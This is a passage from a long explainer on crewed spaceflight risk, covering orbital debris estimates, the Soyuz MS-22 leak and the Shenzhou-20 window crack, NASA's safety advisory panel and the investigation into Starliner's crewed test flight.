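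### Where the evidence is thin

The evidence for small debris comes from different instruments depending on the debris's size. *ORDEM 4.0* (Matney, Vavrin and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources for the next version of the model.

| Particle size | Main evidence | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1 mm | Impact marks on Shuttle windows and radiators | 1995–2011 |
| About 3 to 8 mm | Goldstone radar, mostly as a check on the model | 2016–2022 |
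| Over 5.5 mm | HUSIR, a radar in Massachusetts | 2016–2022 |
| Over 10 cm, in low orbits | US catalogue of tracked objects | 1957–2022 |

Little direct evidence exists for debris between 1 mm and about 3 mm, the range that includes the particles most likely to penetrate a Soyuz. Matney and colleagues report that uncertainty is highest near 1 mm, where the risk to spacecraft is also greatest. Estimates of the smallest debris still rely mainly on impacts to the Shuttle's windows and radiators, because nothing as large and well studied has collected impacts since the Shuttle retired in 2011.

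According to the station study, the flux at these sizes could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The 78.6% chance of a penetration could therefore be as low as 50% or as high as 90%. For the hypothetical capsule, an error of a factor of two in either direction would put the total risk between 1 in 367 and 1 in 217. The limit of 1 in 270 is well inside that range.

ORDEM 4.0 may change the estimates again. Earlier versions represented debris as spheres, but the new one will use cylinders, from long rods to flat discs. Hyde and colleagues expect shape to have a significant effect on the calculated risk, and plan to repeat their station analysis when the new model is ready.

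### Checking the model against returned capsules

NASA has compared the model with damage on SpaceX's original cargo Dragon, which made 20 trips to the station between 2012 and 2020. *SpaceX Dragon Spacecraft Post Flight MMOD Inspection Campaign* (Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues, 2023) describes how inspectors examined each returned capsule with a flashlight and a magnifying lens, ruled out tool marks and handling damage, and measured the remaining marks. They found 315 impact marks, about one for every two days at the station. At that rate, a six-month stay would leave about 90 marks on the same area.

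The number of marks generally agreed well with Bumper's predictions, which is useful evidence because the predictions combined the flux, the capsule's position and its exposure time. However, the largest particle was only about 0.45 mm across, and inspectors estimated particle sizes from the marks using a ratio measured in laboratory tests. The comparison therefore supports the model for particles that a heat shield survives, but much less so for particles large enough that they could destroy one.

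The inspectors also concentrated on the side of each capsule that heats up less during re-entry, because charring hides small marks on the other side. By late 2023, they had chemically analysed only six of the 40 samples cut from the capsules. Analysing more would help show which particles were steel, which is important for estimating the risk.

### Is debris risk irreducible?

Engineers and mission planners can reduce the risk from orbital debris because they control many of the factors that affect the chance of a particle hitting a vulnerable surface and killing someone. They cannot change the number of particles in orbit, however, and about 27% of the station's calculated risk comes from natural particles, which would remain even if all man-made debris disappeared.

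Shielding is designers' most direct defence against orbital debris. About half the area of the International Space Station's core modules has a Whipple shield, in which a thin outer wall breaks up a particle before it reaches the inner one. Many forward-facing areas also have layers of tough fabric between the walls, which help to stop aluminium particles up to about 10 mm wide. In 2012, Russian engineers improved the much weaker shields on Soyuz and its cargo counterpart, Progress, to stop particles of about 2.5 mm instead of 2 mm. Because those vehicles account for most of the station's risk of penetration, the improvement reduced the station's calculated risk from 9.0% in 2012 to 5.2% in 2013.

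Engineers can also concentrate shielding where it helps most. Just 15 areas, covering less than 4% of the station's surface, account for 60% of the risk. But shields are heavy, and a window or heat shield has to be exposed to the air during re-entry. NASA OIG (2024) reported that NASA did not intend to add more protection to the station and its vehicles because of the high cost and technical difficulty. NASA therefore accepted a risk that could still be reduced, based on a judgment about what was reasonably practicable.

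A spacecraft's risk from debris also depends on its orientation, because debris mostly hits the side facing the direction of travel. The National Academies' *Risk Mitigation* describes the Shuttle's orientation as a major influence on its risk. When cargo Dragons were at the station, the side that would get hottest on re-entry faced backwards, where less debris would hit it. A detachable section called the trunk covered most of the main heat shield.

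The station study suggests that where a ship docks can greatly affect its risk of penetration. Progress ships docked at the rear had about 0.007 expected penetrations per year, compared with 0.014 for those at the Pirs docking compartment. Better shielding does not explain the difference, because the ships at the rear had spent more of their time with the older, weaker shields. Planners cannot put every vehicle in the safest place, though, because several need to dock at once.

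Shorter stays reduce each crew's exposure to debris, but they can increase the total risk if NASA wants to keep the station occupied. Suppose a capsule has a combined ascent and entry risk of 1 in 500 and a debris risk of 1 in 500 over 210 days. One 210-day mission has a risk of 0.4%. Two 105-day missions would each have a risk of 0.3%, which a crew might reasonably prefer, but their combined risk would be 0.6% because they need an extra launch and landing.

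### The leak on Soyuz MS-22

On 14 December 2022, just before a planned spacewalk, the Soyuz MS-22 capsule docked to the station began spraying coolant into space and eventually lost all of it. Without coolant, engineers expected the temperature inside to exceed 40°C, with high humidity, if three people rode the capsule home. NASA's *International Space Station Operations, Soyuz Status Update* (2023) reported that the capsule was not viable for a normal return but was available in an emergency.

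The leak and the loss of cooling are certain, but their cause is less certain. A Russian-led investigation concluded that a natural particle 1 mm wide had hit a coolant pipe in the radiator at 7 km/s. The Space Review's *Persistent cooperation on the space station* reports that Sergei Krikalev, head of human spaceflight at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said the particle's speed and direction ruled out orbital debris. The speed is weak evidence, because the station study uses a similar speed, 7.5 km/s, for debris impacts, but the direction may be more persuasive.

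NASA's station manager accepted the investigation's explanation, and images of the damage supported it. But the radiator was on a part of Soyuz that burns up during re-entry, so nobody could examine the hole on the ground. In 2024 NASA OIG still called the event a "probable" strike and did not say whether the object was a natural particle or debris.

The accident also shows why an estimate of debris risk has to include more than holes in the cabin. A millimetre-sized hole in a pipe disabled the capsule while its crew were safe inside the station. They could wait there for a replacement, so the damage delayed their return instead of killing them. NASA astronaut Frank Rubio's planned six-month mission lasted 371 days.

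Waiting carried risk. NASA and its partners had no specific plan for a crew whose return vehicle was damaged, and the replacement, MS-23, took about ten weeks to arrive. In an evacuation before then, Rubio would have left in a Crew Dragon, where mission controllers had moved his seat. The two Russian cosmonauts would have used the damaged Soyuz, which would have stayed cooler with two people aboard than with three.

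### The cracked window on Shenzhou-20

In November 2025, three Chinese astronauts were due to return from the Tiangong space station in their Shenzhou-20 capsule. David reports that the day before, their commander, Chen Dong, noticed damage to a window during final checks. The damage looked like a triangular mark in paint. The crew photographed it from several angles, and cameras on the station's robotic arm took pictures from outside.

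Engineers found cracks all the way through the outermost of the window's three panes. In the worst case, according to CGTN (2025), the outer pane could have come off during re-entry and caused the inner pressure-sealing glass to fail, letting cabin air out and hot gas in. China had two institutes check the danger independently in wind tunnels, then brought the crew home on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, which had just delivered their replacements.

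The cracks are well established, but the evidence for their cause is weaker. On the day of the landing, Xinhua's *China's Shenzhou XX spacecraft found unfit for crewed return* (2025) said that space debris had "most probably" caused them. The capsule's chief designer later gave a preliminary judgement that the particle was less than 1 mm wide. In August 2026, IT之家's *神舟二十飞船受损舷窗高清照如何拍摄* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, described the debris strike as fact but gave no laboratory result.

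Residue in the cracks might show whether orbital debris or a natural particle caused them, because this time the damaged part came back. On the cargo Dragons, the largest mark contained iron, chromium and nickel, which suggested a piece of steel, while the second largest contained sulphur, iron and nickel, which suggested a natural particle. The two marks were similar in size, so size alone would not have distinguished their sources.

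Shenzhou-20 landed empty on 19 January 2026, and its exterior was "generally normal", according to David (2026). The safe landing does not show that China was wrong to bring the crew home in another capsule. Astronauts had fitted a device inside the window before the landing to improve its seal and heat protection, and one success is weak evidence about the chance of a failure. Switching capsules was also relatively easy, because the other one was already docked.

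The swap moved some of the risk to the three astronauts who stayed behind. For 11 days, until an empty Shenzhou-22 launched on 25 November, the damaged capsule was their only way home.

### Inspection and rescue

Both crews avoided returning in a damaged capsule because someone saw the damage and another vehicle was available, two safeguards that are of little use separately.

Suppose a rescue works 98% of the time, the middle of the range NASA gave Commercial Crew analysts. If inspections find 80% of the potentially fatal debris damage to the hypothetical capsule, its total risk falls from 1 in 299 to 1 in 422. If they find only 20%, it falls to 1 in 322. Improving the rescue from 98% to 100% would make almost no difference in either case, so better inspection cameras would reduce the risk more than a slightly more reliable rescue.

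It is hard to know which detection rate is realistic. Coolant spraying into space is easy to see, and the Shenzhou window was in front of the crew. But a small crater in a heat shield might be where no camera can reach, and a particle could hit after the last inspection.

A rescue vehicle also has to be available in time. NASA OIG found that NASA and its partners did not keep vehicles ready to launch for an evacuation, because doing so would cost too much and certifying the vehicles would take extra time. Instead, they decided that a Crew Dragon could carry a fifth person in a similar emergency, at greater risk of injury to that person. China replaced its damaged capsule in about three weeks, so a replacement can arrive much faster than the ten weeks it took for Soyuz.

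### A growing hazard

Both the amount of orbital debris and the estimates of its danger are increasing. By 2025, surveillance networks were tracking about 40,000 objects in orbit, of which about 11,000 were working satellites. An estimated 1.2 million objects were larger than 1 cm. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reported that break-ups in 2024 had added thousands of pieces. It expects the total to keep growing even if launches stop, because break-ups create debris faster than the atmosphere removes it.

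These totals are only a rough guide to the danger for a docked capsule. They cover all orbits and count objects much larger than the millimetre-sized particles that matter most. Atmospheric drag also clears debris faster at the station's altitude than in higher orbits, although debris from above passes through on its way down.

A single event can still change the risk quickly. In November 2021, Russia destroyed its own satellite Cosmos 1408 in a weapons test. The test created at least 1,500 trackable pieces, and the station's crew had to shelter in their return vehicles. NASA released ORDEM 3.2 early the next year to include the fragments. Unlike the switch to ORDEM 3.0, this update reflected a real increase in the hazard.

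A capsule that meets its requirement when NASA certifies it may no longer meet it later if the debris flux rises, even if both the capsule and the model were sound. If the flux at the station grew by 3% a year, for example, a debris risk of 1 in 500 would become 1 in 372 after ten years. Engineers could respond with better shields. Shao Limin of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation told northnews.cn (2026) that his team wanted to strengthen Shenzhou's windows, because a spacecraft can dodge large debris but has to withstand small pieces.

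Future estimates will also depend on how satellite companies behave. ORDEM 4.0 includes five very large satellite constellations and assumes that none of their satellites explode and that 99% are successfully disposed of at the end of their lives. If the companies do worse, capsules will face more debris than the model predicts.

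## Two decades of scrutiny by the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

In 2017, orbital debris was one of the main reasons the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel doubted that Boeing and SpaceX would meet their loss-of-crew requirements. By then the panel had pressed NASA about calculated risk for more than a decade, both asking for numbers and warning against believing them.

Congress created the panel in 1968, after the Apollo 1 fire. Under NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the Administrator appoints up to nine members to six-year terms. No more than four can be NASA employees, and the members choose their own chair. Some members have worked for NASA. Susan Helms, the chair in early 2026, is a former astronaut. Bryan O'Connor, who had joined the panel by the end of 2012, recorded a "no-go" for STS-121 as NASA's chief safety officer.

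The panel can only advise, so it cannot ground a vehicle or refuse a waiver. Its members do not normally carry out detailed technical analyses, so the loss-of-crew estimates they discuss come from others. They also depend on NASA for a budget of about $700,000 a year and for an executive director, who calls the meetings and approves the agendas. Their influence comes mostly from being able to report to Congress and the public. They meet officials in private each quarter and then brief the public by telephone (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Estimates Significant Delays for Starship HLS*). Since the Columbia accident, Congress has also required an annual report that covers NASA's safety culture and its compliance with the accident board's recommendations (NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*).

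### How NASA responds

The charter does not require NASA to accept a recommendation or to reply by a deadline. In practice NASA responds, and the panel tracks each recommendation until closing it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2012* (2013) lists 18 recommendations open at the start of the year. The panel closed 15 of them during the year, and five of its 11 new ones.

The panel may close a recommendation even if NASA rejected it. In 2006 the panel recommended random drug and alcohol testing for NASA's staff and contractors, and in 2011 it asked for testing after serious accidents. NASA declined both, and the panel closed them, noting that the agency had "accepted the risk in this area".

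NASA was more willing to act on requests about calculated risk. The panel had closed all three of these by the end of 2012:

| Recommendation | NASA's response |
|---|---|
| 2010: publish loss-of-crew limits for commercial companies, and put the goal in their contracts | Set limits on loss of crew and loss of mission in a requirements document in December 2011 |
| 2010: prescribe a standard method for analysing the risk of aborts | Covered it in a new edition of its risk assessment guide in January 2012 |
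| 2012: recalculate the space station's risk, taking account of improved debris protection | Estimated a 5.1% chance of losing a crew and a 13.7% chance of having to evacuate over ten years |

If the station's estimated 5.1% risk is spread evenly over the ten years, a six-month stay carries a risk of about 1 in 380. Adding the risk from a capsule that just meets the 1 in 270 requirement gives about 1 in 160 for the whole trip, assuming the two figures do not count any of the same accidents.

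### From single hazards to an overall figure

The panel's 2006 complaint was that NASA had debated two of the Shuttle's 569 known catastrophic hazards before a launch without estimating the total. According to the text that Groen quotes, the panel also found that NASA was using a patchwork of tools, and that programmes defined their risk matrices differently. (A risk matrix is a grid that ranks hazards by likelihood and severity.)

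Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the two disputed hazards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Shuttle, and each of the other 567 had a 1 in 50,000 chance. Together, the two would add about 0.2% to the chance of losing the Shuttle, and the rest about 1.1%. Eliminating both disputed hazards would still leave about 85% of the total risk.

The panel recommended a single process for assessing, communicating and accepting the overall risk of each launch. In 2009 it again asked for stated limits on risk, and in 2011 NASA set an agency-wide threshold and goal. The Shuttle made its last flight that year, so the policy came too late to help with the kind of decision that had prompted the panel's complaint.

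The panel also examined the gap between calculated and actual risk. Its 2011 annual report included NASA's chart of the Shuttle's reconstructed risk, which was far higher on the early flights than models had predicted. NASA's safety office later proposed the safety performance margin, but the agency does not appear to have used it for station missions.

In its report for 2012, the panel still held that "a target is needed" and that it should be reasonably challenging. Companies had to know early how safe their vehicles must be and how they would have to prove it, or they would waste time and money. The panel also objected to an option for companies to fly their own crews before NASA had certified the vehicles, because it feared that a few "possibly lucky" flights would create pressure to cut certification short. The fear was reasonable, since even a vehicle with ten times the permitted risk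 would usually survive its first six missions.

In the same report, the panel urged NASA to be more open with the public about risk and to explain a mission's value as well as its danger. To show that all transport carries risk, the panel listed American deaths in 2009, including 33,868 on the roads and 736 in recreational boating. These are totals, which are a poor guide to the risk of a single trip. If driving were as dangerous per trip as the Commercial Crew limit allows, a car commuter could expect a fatal accident after about 135 working days.

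### Who signs when a vehicle falls short

In 2012 the panel described the formal decision to accept a remaining risk as perhaps the most important part of risk management. It wanted NASA to record each trade-off between safety and cost or schedule, give the reasons, and revisit the decision periodically. It welcomed a plan by the programmes building Orion and its rocket to specify which level of management could accept which risks, but was wary of a proposal to let contractors decide on the less serious ones.

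The panel was also uneasy about technical authority, which it thought was working mainly because NASA had appointed strong people. New rules had put the directors of NASA's centres in the chain of authority, and those directors have great power over the careers of the officials concerned. NASA replied that directors could settle problems before they reached headquarters, but the panel worried that some problems headquarters should see might never get there.

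From 2014, the panel pressed NASA to have named officials formally accept risks. NASA's 2022 risk management rules largely meet this request by assigning each decision to one named person.

### The warnings of 2017

At the panel's May 2017 meeting, Donald McErlean called the loss-of-crew estimate Commercial Crew's "number one safety-related concern". *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that, if the companies missed the requirement, he wanted NASA to formally accept the shortfall, with a full account of the alternatives and consequences and the signatures of the appropriate officials. He did not ask NASA to stop the programme.

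McErlean also said that the requirement had led both companies to make their systems much safer, and that he knew of no area where spending "even a small amount of money" would have made them much safer again. This is close to the test for whether a system is as safe as reasonably practicable, and a vehicle could pass that test without meeting the 1-in-270 requirement.

The panel remained concerned at its next meeting. Its worries included debris and recovering a crew from the ocean after an aborted launch, according to *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* (Bergin, 2017).

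The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017* (2018) predicted that neither company would meet the combined limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry, and that both would struggle to meet 1 in 200 for the whole mission. NASA later found both companies compliant, so the predictions were too pessimistic, at least on paper. The report also warned, citing past experience, against treating such estimates as "an absolute measure of the actual risk". New vehicles have little test data, so the uncertainties are large.

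They thought the analysis was most useful for identifying the main sources of risk, which for both capsules were debris damage while docked and parachute performance. The results had prompted the extra shielding and parachute tests and informed the launch weather rules, which account for where a crew might come down after an abort.

NASA's requirements document linked the limit of 1 in 200 to debris, but the panel explained it differently. It said the mission requirement was still 1 in 270, and the companies had to meet 1 in 200 before counting precautions such as inspections in orbit. Those precautions would then have to cut the risk by about 26% to reach 1 in 270. If the panel was right, NASA had not accepted more risk. Yet in July 2018 GAO found that the contract test still used 1 in 270 and gave no credit for inspections, so even people close to the programme seem to have understood the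 two limits differently.

The firmest condition in the panel's 2017 report concerned the helium tanks in SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and did not include a probability. The tanks are wrapped in composite material and surrounded by liquid oxygen. After a Falcon 9 exploded in 2016, investigators concluded that oxygen had probably become trapped between a tank's liner and its wrapping, where friction or something similar could ignite it. SpaceX redesigned the tanks, but the panel insisted that understanding how they behaved in cold oxygen was "absolutely essential" before NASA could certify them for people.

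The panel was also concerned about SpaceX's plan to load propellant with the crew on board, and urged NASA to look for other hazards in that process. A low estimated probability of a tank fire would mean little until engineers understood what could cause one.

In February 2017 the panel had also asked for evidence that both companies practised disciplined systems engineering, which means making sure a vehicle's parts function together. NASA promised more audits and design reviews. The panel kept the recommendation open because it wanted to see the discipline become part of each company's culture.

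### Are these positions consistent?

It seems odd that the panel called a poor estimate the top safety concern in May and then warned in its annual report that such estimates do not measure the actual risk. The membership had also largely changed since 2006 because members serve six-year terms, so the panel could have changed its mind.

The best argument that the panel was consistent is that it wanted the numbers for purposes an inaccurate estimate can still serve. Adding up hazards helps managers see which ones matter, even if the total understates the risk. A demanding limit gives companies a reason to work on the largest risks, and missing it forces a senior official to explain why the vehicle should fly anyway. On this reading, McErlean worried that NASA might soon have to accept a shortfall, and he wanted it to do so openly. He praised the requirement and cautioned against relying on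 it at the same meeting, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

The panel's general aim also fits this reading. Sanders, its chair at the time, told a House subcommittee that its advice should promote reducing risk to "the lowest reasonable level while still accomplishing the mission". A loss-of-crew estimate can inform that judgement, but it cannot determine what level of risk is reasonable.

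This defence covers most of the record, but two of the panel's requests are harder to reconcile with it. In 2009 the panel wanted limits so that engineers would know how safe was safe enough, and in 2012 it wanted NASA to tell the public how likely the hazards were. Both require a figure reasonably close to the actual risk. A taxpayer who hears "1 in 270" will take it as the chance that someone dies. If the panel thought the true risk could be much higher, it should have asked NASA to publish an allowance for what the model leaves out. The confidence intervals it requested in 2009 would have helped only partly, because they usually describe uncertainty only about the scenarios in the model.

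### Untried steps on Artemis

The panel's recent warnings about the Moon landings rely much less on probabilities. In its 2025 annual report, published in February 2026, it judged the planned Artemis III landing to be high risk because of a "stacking of firsts". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* lists several, including the first operational use of the Starship lander, refuelling in space, new spacesuits, and the first landing at the lunar south pole. The panel also doubted the wisdom of landing a vehicle six times as tall as it is wide on uneven, poorly lit ground.

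According to SpaceQ, the panel also warned that budget cuts would reduce NASA's staff to the smallest number since 1960, and that buying services from companies made it less clear who was accountable for safety.

The panel recommended that NASA re-examine the objectives and design of Artemis III and later missions. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency was already making changes and that the report added urgency. He then changed Artemis III to an Earth-orbit flight in which a crew will practise meeting and docking with test versions of both landers. The first landing is now planned for Artemis IV in 2028.

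On 22 October 2026, the panel praised this change but said it would soon open a similar recommendation about Artemis IV. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) quotes panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, who called for a detailed plan of testing and data collection for every test objective that would also cover the companies' uncrewed demonstrations. NASA requires each lander to make one uncrewed landing and then restart its engine, but not to return to lunar orbit. Unless that changes, astronauts could be aboard the first time a lander ascends from the Moon to lunar orbit.

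Precourt also said the panel had heard that filling the Starship lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the number was six to eight. If each launch had a 99% chance of success, all 22 would succeed about 80% of the time, compared with about 93% for seven. The tankers carry no crew, so a failed launch would mainly threaten the schedule, and the number of launches affects the risk of losing the mission more than the risk of losing the crew.

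These arguments rest on the accumulation of untried steps. The Shuttle's history somewhat supports them, since Groen found that most of a new vehicle's risk comes from designs not yet validated in flight. A list of firsts is a rough guide to where such risks may lie, and analysts can make one without estimating the probability of each risk.

A list of firsts cannot show how many are too many. If a mission depends on seven new steps that each have a 99% chance of working, all seven will work 93% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, all seven will work 70% of the time. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the mission into steps, and every exploration programme has to do some things for the first time.

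Spreading first-time operations over several flights can still make them safer, even if each is just as likely to fail. If docking fails on Artemis III, the crew can return to Earth in Orion, whereas a crew whose lander engine fails on the Moon may have no way home. An uncrewed ascent would test the engine and guidance without risking anyone's life, but it would take time. Isaacman wants the first landing to come ahead of China's and within President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

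## Starliner's crewed test flight

Boeing's Starliner had flown twice without a crew before it carried people, and thrusters had failed on both flights. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in it on 5 June 2024, on a test flight that NASA expected to last eight to 14 days. The estimated risk of losing the crew was 1 in 295, within the contract limit of 1 in 270.

Starliner's service module, which sits behind the crew's capsule, has small thrusters that steer the spacecraft and hold it steady. As Starliner approached the space station on 6 June, its computer shut down five of these thrusters because they were performing poorly. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the spacecraft could no longer move forward and had only degraded control of pitch and yaw, so it could not dock. Controllers got four of the five working again, and Starliner docked. NASA's investigators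 later praised the decision to continue, because backing away or returning directly to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse.

Starliner was also leaking helium. NASA had launched it with one known leak, and two more appeared around the time of docking. The leaks worried managers less, because closing valves stopped them while Starliner was docked. In mid-June Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew programme, said the remaining helium would last 70 hours after undocking, ten times what the trip home required.

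### Eleven weeks of debate

Hours after the docking, Boeing's Mark Nappi called the leaks and thruster failures "pretty small issues". On 18 June, Stich said NASA saw no scenario in which Starliner could not bring the crew home. SpaceNews describes how that confidence declined over the summer.

In July, engineers at NASA's White Sands site in New Mexico fired a thruster on a test stand in the same pattern and reproduced the loss of thrust. When they inspected it, they found that a Teflon seal had swollen in the heat and was restricting propellant flow. Stich said the discovery "upped the level of discomfort". Small thrusters have to keep Starliner pointing the right way while larger ones slow it to leave orbit, and he worried that overheating and helium leaks together might disable several of them during that burn.

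Engineers could explain the blockage in Starliner's thrusters, but they could not predict how much firing would cause it again. NASA also needed to free the docking port for Crew-9, the SpaceX flight that could bring Wilmore and Williams home in 2025. Boeing was willing to fly the crew home on Starliner, but on 24 August NASA decided to send it back empty. All the NASA representatives at the review agreed, although Stich and Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, described the decision as very close.

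Starliner landed safely on 7 September. One thruster on the crew capsule failed on the way down, and The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reported that a redundant thruster had prevented any loss of performance. The investigators later noted that this left no spare for one axis of control. If the remaining thruster had failed too, anyone on board would have died. A crew would have survived this landing, but with less protection than the designers intended.

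### Whether a number decided it

Before the review, NASA (2024) said that a new thruster model and "integrated risk assessments" would feed into it. But the reasons officials gave for the decision did not include a probability of losing the crew or a comparison with a limit. Stich said there was "just too much uncertainty in the prediction of the thrusters". He thought NASA would have chosen differently if it could have predicted their behaviour accurately, according to Astronomy's *NASA announces Boeing Starliner will return to Earth without crew*.

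Mobility Engineering Technology's *Starliner to Perform Uncrewed Return Flight From International Space Station This Week* quotes NASA's announcement that the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet the agency's requirements for human spaceflight. NASA therefore counted disagreement among experts as a reason in itself for the uncrewed return.

Engineers can still include their uncertainty about a fault in a risk calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a return with healthy thrusters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the crew, but engineers see a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the fault and the risk is really 1 in 20. The mean risk is 1 in 169, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility that they have misunderstood the fault.

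Waiting another six months on the station also carried a risk, about 1 in 380 at the rate NASA estimated in 2012. If a normal return is equally safe in either capsule, waiting is safer for Wilmore and Williams once the chance that engineers have misunderstood the thrusters exceeds about 5%. That threshold is fairly low, which may be why officials could agree without quoting a figure. The number of people exposed to the station's dangers stayed about the same, because NASA took two astronauts off Crew-9 to free seats for Wilmore and Williams.

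### Thrusters outside their tested range

NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the redacted report on 19 February 2026. SpaceQ (2026) gives the report's main technical findings. The thrusters on the service module probably lost thrust because some of the oxidiser turned to vapour, the Teflon seals swelled, and the guidance system fired them a lot. Seven of the eight helium manifolds leaked during the mission, probably because the oxidiser degraded their seals. Corrosion was the leading explanation for the failed thruster on the crew capsule. NASA and Boeing were still working on the root causes.

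Engineers qualify a part by testing it in the conditions it is supposed to withstand. Before Starliner's first flight in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. A failure rate measured within the tested range doesn't reliably predict failures outside it, so analysts estimating Starliner's risk would have had little sound data for the conditions that caused the thruster problems.

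Heat is also a shared cause of failure, because the thrusters sit in housings, called doghouses, that trap it. If eight thrusters each failed independently on 1 flight in 50, five or more would fail on the same flight only about once in 6 million flights. Five failures on one approach are therefore strong evidence of a common cause.

The investigators also found that Starliner lacked the required two-fault tolerance for the burn that brings it out of orbit. The flaw had been in the design since early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch. Engineers could find it by carefully checking the design against the rule, without calculating a probability. The flaw could also have distorted the risk estimate if analysts had assumed the spacecraft had a backup that it lacked.

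### How earlier failures became acceptable

Ten thrusters failed on the 2019 flight and three on the uncrewed flight of May 2022, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Between the two flights, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut during a countdown. In a letter to staff, Administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that investigators of these flights had often stopped at the direct cause and applied a fix, or had accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". In some cases they got even the direct cause wrong because they had not followed the data far enough.

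Both uncrewed flights had landed safely despite the failures, and this could easily have looked like evidence that the redundancy worked. Shuttle managers had been similarly reassured by flights that returned with eroded O-rings.

NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and the investigators concluded that this mischaracterised how severe the risk was. If they were right, the official sign-off on that risk gave the crew little protection.

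### A posture of risk acceptance

The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes a passage of the report saying that leaders at Commercial Crew and Boeing consistently conveyed during the mission that they accepted the risk and were ready to undock. Many colleagues found this premature, and it gave the impression that finishing the mission mattered more than thoroughly assessing the danger to the crew. One interviewee recalled people saying, "He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

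Some interviewees thought that experience with the Shuttle had shaped this attitude. Several managers, including the programme manager, had worked in Shuttle operations, where a crew often had no safe place to wait and no other way home. In those cases, accepting some risk to bring the vehicle back was the only realistic choice. Wilmore and Williams, however, could stay on the station and return in another spacecraft.

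Staff from the station programme, flight operations and the technical authorities felt Commercial Crew undervalued or ignored their views. Others had to intervene to ensure engineers analysed more data before the final decision. Many believed the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some stopped speaking up. Interviewees described optimistic presentations that sounded more like lobbying than analysis, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill".

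Some also felt that the burden of proof had been reversed, so that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised the same reversal 21 years earlier.

The meetings made careful analysis harder. They had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it decided the crew's return, and technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data. The Space Review quotes interviewees who remembered yelling, and one who described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". NASA teams outside Commercial Crew felt excluded, while people inside it felt overwhelmed by outside input.

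The interviewees' accounts are very different from what officials and advisers said at the time. On 1 August 2024 Kent Rominger of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said the programme's culture "appears to be healthy". After the decision, Stich described a "tense technical discussion" but said he would not call it a yelling, screaming kind of meeting. The interviewees were recalling events some time later, and much of what they described was perception. But several brought up the unprofessional behaviour without being asked, and the managers had more reason to play it down. The accounts may also describe different stages of the mission, because the investigators found that discussions improved after Boeing changed some key personnel.

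The formal dissent procedure was of limited use while NASA was still deliberating. In mid-August, officials said there was nothing to dissent from yet because NASA had not made a decision. An engineer whose doubts went unheard for weeks could file a formal dissent only once it had.

NASA eventually made the cautious choice and cited its experts' objections as one of the reasons, which is some evidence that the reforms after Columbia worked. But a surprising test result also influenced the decision, and it is hard to know whether the objectors would have prevailed without it.

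### The root causes

The report identified three root causes, all organisational. NASA's "hands-off" approach at the start of the contract left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft to accept it as a service. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside their qualified range. And Commercial Crew accepted more risk because it wanted two successful companies.

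Under the hands-off approach, NASA left design decisions to Boeing, and its teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases", according to a passage of the report that Zimmerman quotes in *NASA on Starliner*. But NASA must understand a company's design to check whether it meets a loss-of-crew requirement, including where the hardware is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested. The contracting approach probably doesn't fully explain Starliner's problems, since SpaceX developed Crew Dragon under the same programme.

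Schedule pressure made things worse. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch, which left little room to start a long test campaign. Witnesses also described a belief that Commercial Crew's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

### A mishap 21 months late

NASA declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, on the day it released the report. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) lists the criteria as at least $2 million in direct costs, the loss of a crewed craft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Starliner had lost control, and Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the threshold. The category includes both the loss of Columbia and a recent belly landing by a NASA research aircraft, so the classification alone does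 not show how close the crew came to dying.

NASA OIG found that classifying the event had taken 21 months and attributed the delay to ambiguous reporting rules. Isaacman's letter also cited concern for the programme's reputation. Commercial Crew had at first investigated itself, which he called inconsistent with NASA's safety culture. Charlie Precourt of the safety panel argued that classifying the event soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home.

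The Inspector General's audit, published on 30 June 2026, also found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in spaceflight, and had accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA had a limited contractual right to Boeing's flight simulator data but did not use that right, so it never fully analysed failures that had occurred in simulations. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists six recommendations, all of which NASA accepted. They include giving NASA access to companies' simulator tests, clarifying the mishap rules, and delaying payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified.

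### What the flight implies about 1 in 295

One bad flight cannot refute an estimated loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 295. Nobody died on Starliner's crewed test flight, so it would count as a success in a simple tally of fatal accidents.

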